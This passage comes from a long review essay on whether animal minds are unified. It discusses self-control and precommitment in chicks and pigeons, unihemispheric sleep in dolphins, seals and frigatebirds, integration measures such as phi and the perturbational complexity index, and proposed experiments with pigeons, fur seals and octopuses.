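
Hershberger argues that a chick chooses what to bring closer, not each leg movement, and that its legs respond automatically to the difference between what it sees and what it wants to see. Walking normally reduces that difference, but in this experiment walking increased it, so the chick walked faster in the wrong direction. On this account, the sight of food didn't override a better plan in many of the chicks, because they had none. Five of the ten chicks whose whole surroundings moved succeeded on fewer than one trial in ten and never got beyond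 the easiest starting position.

The chicks for which only the cup moved are better evidence of conflict. A strip of glittery tape marked the spot where chick and cup would meet, and the chicks learned to walk to it. All but one at some point succeeded four times in a row from the furthest starting position, about 53 centimetres away. Then every one of them got worse and began turning to the cup too early and chasing it away, even though they had already learned a route that worked. Hershberger suggests they were torn between going to the tape and going to the cup.

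One chick in the harder condition succeeded by not looking at the food, rather than by becoming better at resisting the sight of it. It faced the side wall and stepped sideways with its head up, looking above the cup until the tape was directly in front of it. It failed on only six of its last 60 trials. But if it lowered its head at the wrong place, it chased the cup like the others.

### Pigeons that remove a later choice

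Some pigeons also avoid a temptation in advance, which is called *precommitment*. Howard Rachlin and Leonard Green (1972) let pigeons choose between two seconds of access to grain immediately and four seconds of access after a four-second wait. The pigeons took the smaller reward. The experimenters then added an earlier choice between a key that led to the same two options and a key that led only to the larger reward. When this choice came ten seconds earlier, the pigeons preferred the second key (Zentall, 2021, *Basic Behavioral Processes Involved in Procrastination*).

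A pigeon might prefer that key for some other reason, such as liking a simpler display. George Ainslie (1974) controlled for this. His pigeons got a small amount of food at once if they pecked a key and a larger amount later if they left it alone. Most pecked it on more than 95% of trials. Pecking a different key earlier could prevent the tempting one from becoming available, and three of the ten birds consistently pecked this earlier key. They did not peck it when it had no such effect. Ainslie concludes in *Annotated Bibliography* that these birds were motivated to forestall their own future behaviour.

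Precommitment sometimes fails when a pigeon can still give in. In *Commitment using punishment* (1996), pigeons could choose an option that would punish them if they later took the smaller reward. They occasionally chose this option and then took the smaller reward anyway.

### One discounting curve or two controllers

Precommitment requires only that the pigeon's preference change as the rewards get closer, not that a patient part of the bird restrain an impatient part. *Preference reversal and delayed reinforcement* (Ainslie and Herrnstein, 1981) demonstrated this change in six pigeons. The birds chose between two seconds of access to food after a delay *D* and four seconds of access after *D* + 4 seconds. When *D* was almost zero, all six preferred the smaller reward. By the time *D* had reached eight seconds, all six had switched to the larger one. When *D* returned to almost zero, four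 switched back and two kept choosing the larger reward.

Whether one process can explain this depends on how a reward loses value with delay. If it loses the same percentage every second, its value is *Ae*^(−*kD*), where *A* is its size and *k* is the rate of loss. The value of the larger reward divided by that of the smaller is then

4*e*^(−*k*(*D* + 4)) / 2*e*^(−*kD*) = 2*e*^(−4*k*).

*D* has disappeared, so adding the same delay to both rewards can never reverse the preference. Value could instead follow a *hyperbolic* curve,

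*V* = *A* / (1 + *kD*),

which falls steeply at first and then flattens out. If *k* is 1, the immediate small reward is worth 2 and the larger one is worth 4/5, or 0.8. Ten seconds earlier, they are worth 2/11 and 4/15, so the larger one is now ahead. A single curve is enough to reverse the preference.

Two controllers can do the same. Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2012), in *Don’t Let Me Do That!*, describe a model in which many processes each discount exponentially at a different rate, and the average of their curves is close to a hyperbola. Even two processes will do, for example one with a *k* of 1 and another with a *k* of 0.05:

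| How the animal values rewards | Small reward now, large in 4 seconds | Both 10 seconds further away |
|---|---|---|
| One hyperbolic curve | 2.00 against 0.80 | 0.18 against 0.27 |
| Average of a fast and a slow exponential curve | 2.00 against 1.67 | 0.61 against 0.99 |

A pigeon guided only by the fast process would always choose the small reward, and one guided only by the slow process would always choose the large one. With these rates, a pigeon guided by their average would switch to the large reward once both rewards were about 0.4 seconds further away, compared with three seconds for the single curve. Both models produce a reversal, and different rates would move either switching point, so the reversal alone can't show which kind of mind a pigeon has.

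Kurth-Nelson and Redish tested four computer models of learning and found that only the one with many discounting processes could precommit. This seemed to favour several processes over one, but *Discounting of reward sequences* reports that one of the failed models, which uses a single value for each future reward, could also precommit after a small change.

Kurth-Nelson and Redish also note that different kinds of system could cause the reversal. A system that plans ahead might favour the larger reward until the smaller one is close enough to trigger an inherited tendency to approach food. The planning system might predict this and avoid the situation. Or the pigeon might have learned from experience which early peck leads to more food, without foreseeing the reversal. They say nobody knows how much precommitment depends on such foresight.

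The pigeon may be misjudging the time it has to wait rather than being impatient. *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks* discusses the possibility that animals underestimate the wait *after* a reward, which experimenters usually adjust so that every trial lasts equally long. Giving the animals a clear signal of this wait makes them choose the larger reward more often. An animal that ignored the wait after the reward might compare only food per second of waiting beforehand, which is 2/*D* for the small reward and 4/(*D* + 4) for the large one. The small reward has the higher rate when *D* is below four seconds and the large reward has the higher rate when *D* is above it, so this mistake would also reverse the pigeon's preference as *D* increased.

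### Which undifferentiated minds the results rule out

In rats, the maze and prefrontal experiments refute the claim that one process connects every situation with one action. They also refute the claim that a rat's effort always matches how much it wants the reward, since an overtrained rat will work for food it no longer wants. The evidence for pigs and chicks is weaker, but it suggests competing tendencies. None of this refutes the hypothesis for a spider or a newly hatched chick, whose behaviour might still depend on fewer processes.

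A narrower version of the hypothesis also remains possible, in which an animal has several ways of choosing but no faculty for restraining the others. The infralimbic region allows a habit to prevail over a goal, but in the maze each memory only inclines the animal toward one route. The sidestepping chick and the precommitting pigeons avoided a temptation without having to resist it when it was in front of them.

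These results don't support Freud's division between id and ego either. A habit is automatic, as the id is supposed to be, but it is learned from the outside world, which Freud thought the ego dealt with. The pigs' rooting is inherited, but it is also a competent way to find food in soil, so it is closer to Hartmann's idea of an instinct than to a blind urge. Rats with damage to the prelimbic region kept pressing a lever for food they didn't want, rather than showing the primitive desires that damage to an ego might release. Kurth-Nelson and Redish count at least three systems that guide choice, for habits, planning and inherited reactions, and no two of them match the id and ego.

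Ainslie has tried to keep some of Freud's observations without dividing the mind into parts as Freud did. According to *Cognitive requirements of competing neuro-behavioral decision systems*, he links the preference for an immediate reward to Freud's pleasure principle and the willingness to wait to the reality principle. But if a single hyperbolic curve describes a pigeon's preferences, its choice to peck the early key and its later preference for the small reward differ only in how far away the food is. The conflict would then be between the animal's preferences at two times, ten seconds apart, not between two parts of its mind.

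## Brain recordings: half-brain sleep and measures of integration

One half of a dolphin's brain can sleep while the other stays awake, which biologists call *unihemispheric sleep*. This is perhaps the most striking evidence from healthy animals that the two halves of a brain can work separately.

Researchers detect half-brain sleep with an *electroencephalogram* (EEG), which records the combined voltage of many neurons through electrodes on the head or the surface of the brain. In an alert animal, neurons fire at different times, so the voltage changes are small and fast. In deep sleep, large groups of neurons fire together and then fall silent together, which produces large waves that repeat up to four times a second. When a dolphin sleeps with half its brain, these slow waves appear on only one side.

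### Sleeping with half a brain

*Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* reports that whales and dolphins spend 70 to 90% of their sleep with only one half of the brain asleep. Fur seals, sea lions, walruses, manatees and several birds also sleep with one half at a time, or more deeply with one half than the other, according to *Local Aspects of Avian Non-REM and REM Sleep*. This has an obvious benefit for mammals that live in the sea, which can keep swimming and come up to breathe.

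Several findings suggest that half of a dolphin's brain is really asleep in this state, which some researchers have doubted because the dolphin moves. *Is Sleep Essential?* points out that the thalamus on the sleeping side also shows slow waves, and that this side uses less energy. Deboer (2026), in *Global and Regional Vigilance*, describes an experiment in which researchers kept only one hemisphere of a dolphin from sleeping. Afterwards, only that hemisphere made up for the lost sleep.

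On land, fur seals sleep mostly with both halves of the brain, but in water they sleep mostly with one. A seal in water usually lies on its side and paddles with one front flipper, and the hemisphere opposite that flipper stays awake. Kendall-Bar, Vyssotski and colleagues (2019), in *Eye state asymmetry during aquatic unihemispheric slow wave sleep*, filmed two northern fur seals that sometimes slept on their fronts, which left both eyes visible. During half-brain sleep, the eye opposite the sleeping hemisphere was closed 99.4% of the time. The other eye was open for about a quarter of the time, in glances that lasted a little under two seconds and came about eight times a minute.

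Their "waking" hemisphere was not fully alert, either. Its slow waves had 1.4 to 5 times as much power as when the seal was quietly awake, compared with 7 to 23 times in the sleeping hemisphere. Deboer reports that the waking half of a fur seal's brain releases more acetylcholine, a chemical that helps keep the cortex awake, but that the release of histamine, noradrenaline and serotonin does not differ between the halves. He suggests that structures deep in the brain control which half sleeps.

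### Asleep in the air and awake for 15 days

Great frigatebirds fly over the ocean for weeks but can't rest on the water. In *Evidence that birds sleep in mid-flight*, Rattenborg, Voirin and colleagues (2016) recorded both hemispheres of 14 females on flights of up to ten days from the Galápagos Islands. The birds slept for about 41 minutes a day in the air, or 2.9% of the time, compared with 53% on land. Sleep episodes in flight typically lasted about 11 seconds, though one lasted nearly six minutes.

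To measure how one-sided the sleep was, the researchers compared the slow-wave activity in the left hemisphere (*L*) and the right (*R*):

*A* = (*L* − *R*) / (*L* + *R*).

The researchers classed sleep as unihemispheric when *A* was at least 0.6 in either direction, meaning that one half of the brain had at least four times as much slow-wave activity as the other. By this standard, about a third of the birds' slow-wave sleep in flight was unihemispheric. In another 28%, slow-wave activity was roughly equal in the two halves, and the birds kept soaring during this sleep too.

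A frigatebird can therefore stay in the air with both halves of its brain asleep. Its smooth flight during half-brain sleep doesn't show that the waking half is steering, just as the coordinated walking of a rat without a cortex doesn't show that the cortex controls the legs. The waking half may be more useful for watching than for steering. When the left hemisphere was more deeply asleep, the birds circled left 65% of the time and right 9% of the time. The left eye sends its signals to the right hemisphere, which was more awake, so a bird circling left would be able to look where it was going. The researchers inferred which eye was open, because they could not see the birds' eyes in flight.

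Dolphins can stay watchful for much longer than most mammals. In *Dolphins Can Maintain Vigilant Behavior through Echolocation for 15 Days without Interruption*, Branstetter, Finneran and colleagues (2012) kept two dolphins in a floating pen with eight underwater stations around its edge. At unpredictable times, one station began to return artificial echoes whenever a dolphin aimed its clicks there. The dolphin had two minutes to find the echo and press a paddle. It usually got fish for doing so. In three five-day sessions, a female named SAY found at least 96% of the targets, and a male named NAY found 75 to 86%. SAY later did the task for 15 days with almost no mistakes, until a winter storm ended the experiment.

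Half-brain sleep might explain this, but the researchers did not record brain activity. A dolphin could also have stopped scanning for a minute at a time without missing much, since each target lasted two minutes. If SAY did sleep with one half of her brain and then the other, both halves must have been able to do the task. But both could have learned it during her training, which took place in ordinary waking hours, so this would not show that one half had learned it from the other.

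### Why one waking half does not make two streams

Birch and colleagues regard half-brain sleep as suggestive but not conclusive evidence of more than one stream of consciousness. A dolphin could have two streams at once only if both halves of its brain were conscious at the same time. If the sleeping half experiences nothing, the dolphin has a single stream, which depends on the left half at some times and the right half at others. Bayne proposed something similar for split-brain patients in his switch model.

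The sleeping half may still experience something. People woken from deep sleep sometimes report dreams, so a dolphin might listen for sharks with one half of its brain while it dreams with the other. Dolphins can't report dreams, and the slow waves don't show whether the sleeping half is dreaming.

Half-brain sleep suggests that each hemisphere can support waking behaviour while the other contributes little. This doesn't mean that a fully awake dolphin has two minds, because hemispheres that can work separately may still support a single mind when both are awake. The same objection applies to Puccetti's argument about human hemispheres. The evidence for two minds would be stronger if a dolphin forgot what it had just learned whenever its waking hemisphere fell asleep and the other woke.

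Sleep can also occur in regions smaller than a hemisphere. Deboer describes sleep-deprived rats in which small groups of neurons briefly fell silent, as they do in sleep, while the rats were awake and moving. These lapses coincided with failures in a reaching task. In people, one hemisphere sleeps less deeply than the other on the first night in a sleep laboratory, and parts of a sleepwalker's cortex are probably awake. If every boundary between sleeping and waking tissue separated two minds, the number of minds in a tired rat would change within seconds.

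### Measuring what two halves share

Sleep recordings show what state each half of a brain is in, but not how much the halves have to do with each other. Researchers have several ways to put a number on this. The simplest start from *entropy*, which measures how uncertain we are about the state of a system:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

where *p* is the probability of each possible state and the sum runs over all of them. The unit is the *bit*, the uncertainty of one fair coin toss.

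Imagine a brain with two halves, each of which is on or off with equal probability. Each half has an entropy of 1 bit. *Shared information*, also called mutual information, is the amount by which finding out the state of one half reduces our uncertainty about the other:

*I* = *H*(left) + *H*(right) − *H*(both).

Suppose that the halves agree 90% of the time. Then both are on 45% of the time, both are off 45% of the time, and each of the two possible mismatches occurs 5% of the time. Their joint entropy is

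−2(0.45 log₂ 0.45) − 2(0.05 log₂ 0.05) ≈ 1.47 bits,

so they share 1 + 1 − 1.47 = 0.53 bits.

| The two halves | Joint entropy | Shared information |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Agree 90% of the time | 1.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Always identical | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Identical halves share as much information as possible, but the whole brain has only two states, all on and all off, which is no more than one half has by itself. Such a brain is unified but not *differentiated*, because it doesn't have many distinct states. Something similar happens in a sleeping hemisphere, where large groups of neurons switch on and off together. Independent halves have four states between them, but nothing joins them. A good measure of an integrated mind should therefore be low for both identical and independent halves. Shared information doesn't meet this requirement, because it is highest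 when the halves are identical.

Shared information also doesn't require any connection between the halves. Suppose that a structure deep in the brain is on or off at random, and each half independently copies it 94.7% of the time. The halves agree when both copy it correctly or both get it wrong, which happens with a probability of

0.947² + 0.053² ≈ 0.90.

They again share about 0.53 bits, although no signal passes between them. For the same reason, coordinated activity in monkeys' hemispheres after surgery doesn't by itself show that the hemispheres are communicating.

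### Giving the brain a jolt

One way to find out whether activity in one place affects activity in another is to cause some and see where it goes. The *perturbational complexity index* does this with a brief pulse to the cortex and an EEG recording of the response. *Evaluating the Effect of Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation on Disorders of Consciousness* describes the original version for people, in which the pulse is magnetic. A computer converts the response into a grid of ones and zeros that shows which parts of the cortex were active at each moment. It then compresses the grid, much as one would compress a computer file. In words, the index is

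complexity of the grid / complexity of a random grid with the same share of ones.

If the response stays in one small area or is the same everywhere, the grid compresses well and the index is low. It is high only if the response spreads and differs from place to place. Compared with shared information, the index adds an intervention and a penalty for uniformity.

Arena, Comolatti and colleagues (2021), in *General Anesthesia Disrupts Complex Cortical Dynamics in Response to Intracranial Electrical Stimulation*, were the first to measure it directly in living animals other than people. They implanted electrodes in rats and gave a one-millisecond electrical pulse to the right motor cortex every ten seconds. They used a newer formula:

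index = number of components × average number of state changes per component.

A *component* is a pattern of activity across the electrodes that varies separately from the other patterns. In nine rats, the anaesthetic propofol reduced the average number of components from 4.4 to 1.6 and of state changes from 9.4 to 4.1. The response therefore became less varied across the cortex and over time. For the first few hundredths of a second, the response was about as complex as in waking rats. Then the fast activity faded in most places, probably because the neurons stopped firing, and the complex later part of the response never developed.

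Nilsen, Arena and Storm (2024), in *Exploring effects of anesthesia on complexity, differentiation, and integrated information*, give averages for the same group of rats under two other drugs. *Cortico-thalamo-cortical interactions modulate electrically evoked EEG responses in mice* reports a similar fall in mice, with all 31 scoring lower under anaesthesia.

| Animals | Drug | Awake | Anaesthetised |
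|---|---|---|---|
| Rats | Propofol | 42.4 | 6.6 |
| Rats | Sevoflurane | 34.7 | 9.0 |
| Rats | Ketamine | 42.1 | 22.9 |
| Mice | Isoflurane | 45.5 | 16.5 |

Ketamine had the smallest effect. People on ketamine often have vivid dreams or hallucinations while unresponsive, and their scores stay high, as scores do in dreaming sleep. The index therefore tracks something other than whether an animal responds to the world.

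This measure is less informative about how many minds there are. Activity spreads from one place to others after the pulse, but the signal may travel through the thalamus instead of directly across the cortex. The response could also be complex within one hemisphere and barely reach the other. A single score for the whole brain would not distinguish this from a response that engaged both hemispheres.

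### Integrated information

Tononi's integrated information theory proposes a different quantity, called *phi* (Φ), which measures how much a system's parts do together that they don't do separately. In an early and simple version, one asks how well the present state of the whole predicts its next state, and subtracts how well each part predicts its own next state:

Φ = *I*(whole now, whole next) − *I*(left now, left next) − *I*(right now, right next).

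The two imaginary halves show how this works. Suppose that each starts on or off at random and then follows a fixed rule.

| Rule | Whole predicts itself | Halves predict themselves | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent halves each keep their own state | 2 bits | 1 + 1 bits | 0 |
| Independent halves swap states at each step | 2 bits | 0 + 0 bits | 2 |
| Identical halves each keep their own state | 1 bit | 1 + 1 bits | −1 |

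When the halves swap states, they share no information at any single moment, but predicting either half's next state requires knowing the other's current state. Phi detects this influence, which a measure of shared information at one moment misses.

The formula gives identical halves a score of −1 because both carry the same bit and it subtracts that bit twice, but a negative amount of integration makes no sense. *Convergent transcriptomic and connectomic controllers of information integration and its anaesthetic breakdown* (Luppi, Uhrig and colleagues, 2026) uses a revised formula that adds the duplicated information back. Identical halves then score zero, as they should if one is only a copy of the other.

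Luppi and colleagues applied this formula to brain scans of 15 people, 5 macaques, 4 marmosets and 43 mice. They calculated phi for every pair of brain regions and averaged the results. The average fell under anaesthesia in all four species, and with every drug except one combination in mice. It rose again when the people woke up. It also rose when the researchers woke macaques by stimulating the thalamus while the anaesthetic was still flowing, so the drug's presence alone can't explain the low values.

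The result can depend on the formula, though. *A synergistic workspace for human consciousness revealed by Integrated Information Decomposition* reports that when people lost consciousness, the revised phi fell consistently but the original did not. There is a good mathematical reason to prefer the revised version. But an average over pairs of regions can't reveal information that only three or more regions carry together, or show where a brain might divide into separate systems.

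### Phi in a fruit fly

The later version of the theory requires a much longer calculation. Leung, Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Integrated information structure collapses with anesthetic loss of conscious arousal in Drosophila*, carried out most of it on recordings from 13 fruit flies, each with 15 recording channels in a line from the edge of the brain to the centre. The main steps were:

1. Convert each channel's voltage to 1 or 0, depending on whether it is above or below its median.
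2. Estimate how likely each pattern of ones and zeros is to lead to each state four milliseconds later.
3. For every group of channels, calculate how far its present state narrows down the past and future states of the system, beyond what its pieces would do separately.
4. Divide the system in two, replace the influence of one side on the other with random noise, and measure how much the results of step 3 change. Repeat this for every possible division. Phi for the whole system is the smallest change.

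Phi uses the smallest change because a system is only as integrated as the weakest connection between its parts. If signals flow in only one direction, phi is zero, because a cut in the return direction removes no connections and so changes nothing.

The researchers applied this to each of the 1,365 possible sets of four channels. Phi was above zero in waking flies and fell under the anaesthetic isoflurane in 12 of the 13 flies. It fell throughout the brain, including the outer areas that process vision, where many biologists thought signals flowed mostly one way. The flies' brains may therefore have more feedback than expected. But Leung and colleagues recorded the brain's activity without stimulating it, so some of the apparent influence between channels could come from a common input.

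They also compared the separate values for groups of one, two, three and four channels. They had expected the values for larger groups to fall proportionally more, because anaesthetics disrupt long-distance communication, but the values for single channels fell the most. Munoz, Leung and colleagues (2020), in *General anesthesia reduces complexity and temporal asymmetry of the informational structures*, similarly found that isoflurane reduced the complexity of the signal from even one channel in a fly's brain. Anaesthesia evidently changes activity at each site as well as communication between sites, and it is hard to tell how much each change contributes to the fall in phi.

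The full set of 15 values for each four-channel system distinguished waking from anaesthesia in individual flies better than the single total did. The pattern of values should also be more useful than the total for questions about unity, because two brains with the same phi could have their weakest links in different places.

### Objections to the measures

Nobody can calculate the full phi of a whole brain, because there are too many ways to divide it. There are 7 ways to split four channels into two groups, 16,383 ways to split 15 channels, and about 6 × 10²⁹ ways to split 100. A fly's brain has more than 100,000 neurons. Researchers therefore use small samples or approximations, and the approximations don't always agree with other measures.

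Nilsen and colleagues found a clear case of this when they calculated five approximations of integrated information from their rats' ordinary EEG, recorded before each pulse. Under propofol, the perturbational index fell by more than four fifths, but the averages of all five approximations rose. Only the rise in *geometric integrated information*, from 0.027 to 0.063, was statistically significant. If these figures measured the integration that consciousness requires, the rats would have been more conscious under the anaesthetic.

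One possible explanation is that the thalamus was driving the whole cortex at once, which would make its regions look integrated even if they had stopped communicating. Another is that each region was no longer responding in its own way. The researchers looked for signs of a common source of noise and found no change between waking and anaesthesia, but this doesn't rule out a rhythm from the thalamus. Their result also seems to conflict with the fall that Luppi and colleagues found. The two groups used different formulas, and one recorded electrical activity over milliseconds while the other recorded blood flow over seconds. "Integrated information" is therefore not yet a single quantity comparable across studies.

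The theory itself is also controversial. It is attractive for counting subjects because it implies that, where systems overlap, only the one with the most phi is conscious. A dolphin would contain two subjects if each hemisphere had more phi than the two together. But the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out in 2014 that some very simple arrangements of logic gates could have more phi than a human brain. Tononi accepted that a simple grid of this kind could be conscious, while many critics see this as a reason to reject the theory. Someone who rejects the theory can still use phi to measure how a brain's parts interact, but not to count subjects.

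Researchers have mostly tested these measures by whether they distinguish waking from sleep or anaesthesia, which much simpler measures can also do. *Decreased electrocortical temporal complexity distinguishes sleep from wakefulness* (González, Cavelli and colleagues, 2019) reports that rats' brain signals rise and fall less predictably in waking than in sleep. According to *Spontaneous and Perturbational Complexity in Cortical Cultures*, measures of the complexity of spontaneous activity can capture differentiation but generally not integration. A measure can therefore pass the usual test without detecting integration. A harder test would compare animals that are equally awake but differ in how much information their brain halves can share, such as an intact cat and a split-brain cat.

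## Experiments that could separate the hypotheses

Recordings can show that activity in one part of an animal's brain affects another part, but to find out whether the animal can use two pieces of information together, researchers have to give it a problem that requires both. Few established tests of unity include such a problem.

### What the existing tests leave open

In 2020 Birch and colleagues listed six kinds of experiment that bear on whether an animal's mind is unified. Each can count against some of the five hypotheses, but none can narrow them down to one.

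| Test | Question | What it can count against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interocular transfer | Can the animal do with one eye what it learned with the other? | Subjects with separate memories, if it can | Whether a failure comes from two subjects, partial unity or a memory tied to one pathway |
| Meta-control | Can it settle a conflict between what its two eyes have learned? | An undifferentiated mind, if either eye's rule can prevail | Whether one subject chooses or one of two wins |
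| Cross-modal integration | Can it combine information from different senses? | A separate subject for each sense, if it can | Whether the mind is undifferentiated or integrated |
| Visuospatial bias | Does it prefer one eye for a particular task? | An undifferentiated mind, if it does | Whether the specialised halves share information |
| Multitasking | Does it divide two tasks between its hemispheres? | An undifferentiated mind, if it does | Whether each half has its own subject |
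| Sleep recordings | Can half of its brain sleep alone? | An undifferentiated mind, though only weakly | How many streams of experience it has when fully awake |

Four of these tests mainly show that an animal has specialised or separable parts, which is expected under every hypothesis except the undifferentiated mind. Transfer and cross-modal tests are more useful because they show whether one part can use what another has learned. But an animal in a transfer test uses one eye at a time, so it never has to combine two things it sees at once. None of the six tests can distinguish the hypothesis that an animal contains several subjects from the hypothesis that there is no subject of the whole animal.

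As Birch and colleagues say, conclusions about consciousness are stronger when several tests agree. But if those tests mostly detect specialisation, their agreement may not show whether the specialised parts share information.

### One picture for each eye

A better test would make each eye's information useless without the other's. Suppose that a pigeon's left eye sees picture A or B while its right eye sees picture X or Y. The bird then pecks one of two keys for food:

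| | Right eye sees X | Right eye sees Y |
|---|---|---|
| Left eye sees A | Left key is correct | Right key is correct |
| Left eye sees B | Right key is correct | Left key is correct |

All four combinations appear equally often, in random order. If the left eye sees A, the right eye is as likely to see X as Y, so A alone gives no clue to the correct key. The same is true of the other three pictures. A bird that uses only one eye's information will be right 50% of the time, however well it has learned.

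In the closest existing test, Manns and Römling taught pigeons a colour ranking with part of it shown to each eye, but a later result weakens its evidence. Manns, Krause and Gao (2017), in *It takes two to tango*, gave 27 pigeons similar training and tested them with one eye at a time and with both. With one eye covered, the birds could use some of what the covered eye had learned, such as that A beats B. But they scored at chance on the covered eye's pair that included C, the colour that was right for one eye and wrong for the other. With both eyes open, they ranked five of the six new pairs correctly, but their preference for B over D, the most important pair, was not statistically significant.

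The conflict over C may have kept the birds from using information that did cross between the halves. The combination task has no such conflict, because no picture is good or bad by itself. It also avoids the argument about whether animals infer a ranking or just follow the values of the colours, because reward gives none of the pictures a higher value than the others. Drake University's *relational learning*, a summary of research on such rankings, reports that models based on reward cannot fully explain animals' choices.

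The best apparatus for this may be the pigeon helmet that Wittek, Matsui and colleagues built for *Unihemispheric Evidence Accumulation in Pigeons* (2021). It has a separate electronic shutter for each eye, which turns opaque within 6 milliseconds and clear within 30. A screen could show A for a tenth of a second while only the left shutter is clear, then X while only the right one is clear, and keep alternating until the bird pecks.

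To check that pigeons can learn the rule, the experimenters should show both pictures to the same eye in one control group, alternating at the same speed. If these birds fail, a failure with two eyes shows nothing about unity. If they succeed, their score is the standard the two-eye birds must match. In occasional trials without food, the experimenters should also leave out one eye's picture. A bird that still scores above 50% in these trials must be using some unintended clue.

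The helmet blocks the view to the side, so the pictures would fall in the part of the visual field where pigeons transfer colour lessons well. These conditions are the most favourable to the integrated-mind hypothesis, but a bird that passed might still be unable to combine two things it sees from the side.

### How many correct answers are enough

In 200 trials, a guessing pigeon will average 100 correct answers. It has about a 4% chance of getting 113 or more, and 113 is the lowest score that passes a one-sided test at the usual 5% level. But if ten birds are guessing, there is about a one in three chance that at least one will pass.

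A score of 113 is also weaker evidence than it sounds. To see why, compare the hypothesis that a bird is right 65% of the time with the hypothesis that it is guessing. For *k* correct answers, the first hypothesis makes the result more likely than the second by a factor of

0.65^*k* × 0.35^(200 − *k*) / 0.5^200.

This factor is about 9,300 for 130 correct answers, but about a quarter for 113. So a score that only just passes the significance test is about four times as likely if the bird is guessing as it is if the bird is 65% accurate.

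Even 130 correct answers would not show that the bird had combined the pictures. Suppose that each half of the brain sees only its own picture and sends a "vote" to a structure that moves the beak. A positive vote favours the left key and a negative one the right. Call the votes for the four pictures *a*, *b*, *x* and *y*. To be right every time, the bird needs

*a* + *x* > 0 and *b* + *y* > 0,

*a* + *y* < 0 and *b* + *x* < 0.

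Adding the first two conditions gives *a* + *b* + *x* + *y* > 0, and adding the other two gives *a* + *b* + *x* + *y* < 0. They cannot both be true, so no set of votes solves the problem.

Votes can get three of the four combinations right, though. If *a* and *x* are 1 while *b* and *y* are −2, the bird will be wrong only for BY, and it will score 75% if the combinations appear equally often. Random variation in the votes can't raise the average above 75%, because any particular set of votes gets at most three combinations right.

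| Score in 200 trials | What it makes unlikely |
|---|---|
| 113 or more | Guessing, using one eye, or letting each half control some of the trials |
| 161 or more | Adding separate votes as well |

A bird must score at least 161 to do significantly better than 75%. Pigeons can probably reach that score if they can learn the rule, since experimenters often train them to 80 or 85% on simpler problems. A voting bird should also fail badly on one of the four combinations, while a bird that combines the pictures should do reasonably well on all of them.

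### How the two halves could cheat

A pigeon with an ordinary screen on each side of its head could solve the problem by turning until one eye saw both pictures. The shutters prevent this by letting each eye see only while its own picture is on the screen.

They don't prevent the bird from using the movement itself as a signal, which would be cross-cueing, as in human split-brain patients. The half that sees A might learn to turn the head slightly to the left, and the other half could feel the turn through the neck. That second half would then only have to learn that X means the left key when the head has turned left.

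To check for such signals, the experimenters could film the bird's head and train a computer to guess from its movements which picture the left eye had seen. If the computer did no better than chance, head movements would be an unlikely explanation. If it did better, the experimenters could hold the head still and let the bird answer by moving its jaws, as Mallin and Delius did.

*Brain Lateralization and Cognitive Capacity* notes that some signals from each eye also reach the hemisphere on the same side, so a pigeon could pass because one or both hemispheres received both pictures. That would still be access unity, but it would not rule out two subjects who each saw both pictures.

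The time an animal has to respond also matters. Wittek and colleagues trained nine pigeons to peck a green square and leave a red one alone. On some trials, the square turned from green to red after 0.1 to 0.6 seconds. In one experiment, the shutters also switched which eye could see at that moment, so the half of the brain that saw red had not seen green. If the halves had been passing information to each other, the switch should have changed the timing of the birds' mistaken pecks, but it made almost no difference. Wittek and colleagues concluded that a single hemisphere makes the decision under time pressure.

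However, in their own computer model, the mistaken pecks come from movements that the birds could no longer stop. If the peck was already under way when the square turned red, the other half had little chance to affect it. The combination task should therefore allow several seconds for some answers and less than one second for others. A bird that passed only with more time would probably have an integrated mind whose parts communicate slowly, which would be hard to detect in an experiment that rewards quick pecks.

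### A lesson for the waking half

Researchers could also teach an animal something while one half of its brain sleeps, then test it while the other half sleeps. Northern fur seals are suitable because they often sleep this way in water. Their eyes are mostly closed, so the lesson should use sound.

Electrodes would record both halves of the seal's brain, and a computer would wait until the left half was asleep, with at least four times as much slow-wave activity as the right. It would then play a low tone and, after a one-second gap, blow a harmless puff of air on the seal's muzzle. A seal that learned the connection would start to pull its head back when it heard the tone. When the right half was asleep, the computer would pair a high tone with the puff in the same way. The gap makes this trace conditioning, and Birch and colleagues report evidence that people learn this way only if they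 are conscious of both events and their order.

The experimenters would later play each tone without the puff during both kinds of half-brain sleep. If each memory stayed in the half that learned it, the seal would respond to the low tone only when the right half was awake and to the high tone only when the left half was. Drowsiness alone could not easily produce this pattern, because the seal would be about equally drowsy in both tests.

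However, posture could also produce this result. A fur seal usually turns onto its other side when the other half of its brain takes over, so the seal might associate the low tone with lying on a particular side. A control group of fully awake seals should therefore learn the tones while lying on one side and hear them again while lying on the other. A speaker that sends vibrations through the skull would also help, because a seal on its side may have one ear under water.

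A more difficult problem is that the tone or the puff might wake the sleeping half, which would then learn along with the other. Experimenters could discard trials in which the sleeping half woke, but a tone that it recognises may be especially likely to wake it, so this could remove the cases in which the memory had reached both halves. They should report the results with and without these trials, and measure how often an unfamiliar tone wakes the seal.

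If the memory did stay on one side, the seal's mind could still be integrated, since sleep may have temporarily stopped the halves from communicating. To check this, the experimenters could let the seal stay fully awake for a day, then test the untrained half again during half-brain sleep. If it now responded, the halves had probably shared the memory while both were awake. If it still didn't, the hypothesis of separate subjects would become more plausible.

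This experiment would be slow because few laboratories keep fur seals and the animals decide when to sleep. It might also fail, since even the waking half of the brain is less alert than usual and might learn nothing. Testing the same tones on fully awake seals and on seals with both halves asleep would show how much learning depends on alertness. If seals can't learn from the tones at all during half-brain sleep, the experiment can't show whether the memory crosses to the other half.

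### Two textures and three arms

The pigeon task can also be adapted for octopuses. One arm reaches into an opaque tube lined with a rough or smooth surface, while a second arm reaches into a tube lined with ridges or dots. A third arm must then reach left or right for food. As with the pictures, neither texture alone predicts which side has the food. The octopus can't see any of these arms, and clean water flows through the tubes so that its suckers can't taste where the food is.

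The octopuses in Gutnick's maze had to use only one texture. Combining two is harder, so the first step would be to let one arm feel both in turn. An octopus that could learn to combine them this way, but consistently scored no better than 75% when two arms felt one texture each, would have trouble combining information between its arms. The experimenters should also try several pairs of arms, because neighbouring arms may share information more easily than distant ones.

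The arms could exchange clues through the body. For example, an arm that stiffens when it touches a rough surface might tug on the base of another arm. The experimenters could measure these tugs with sensors, then reproduce them with a soft cord to see whether the tugs alone make the third arm reach in a particular direction.

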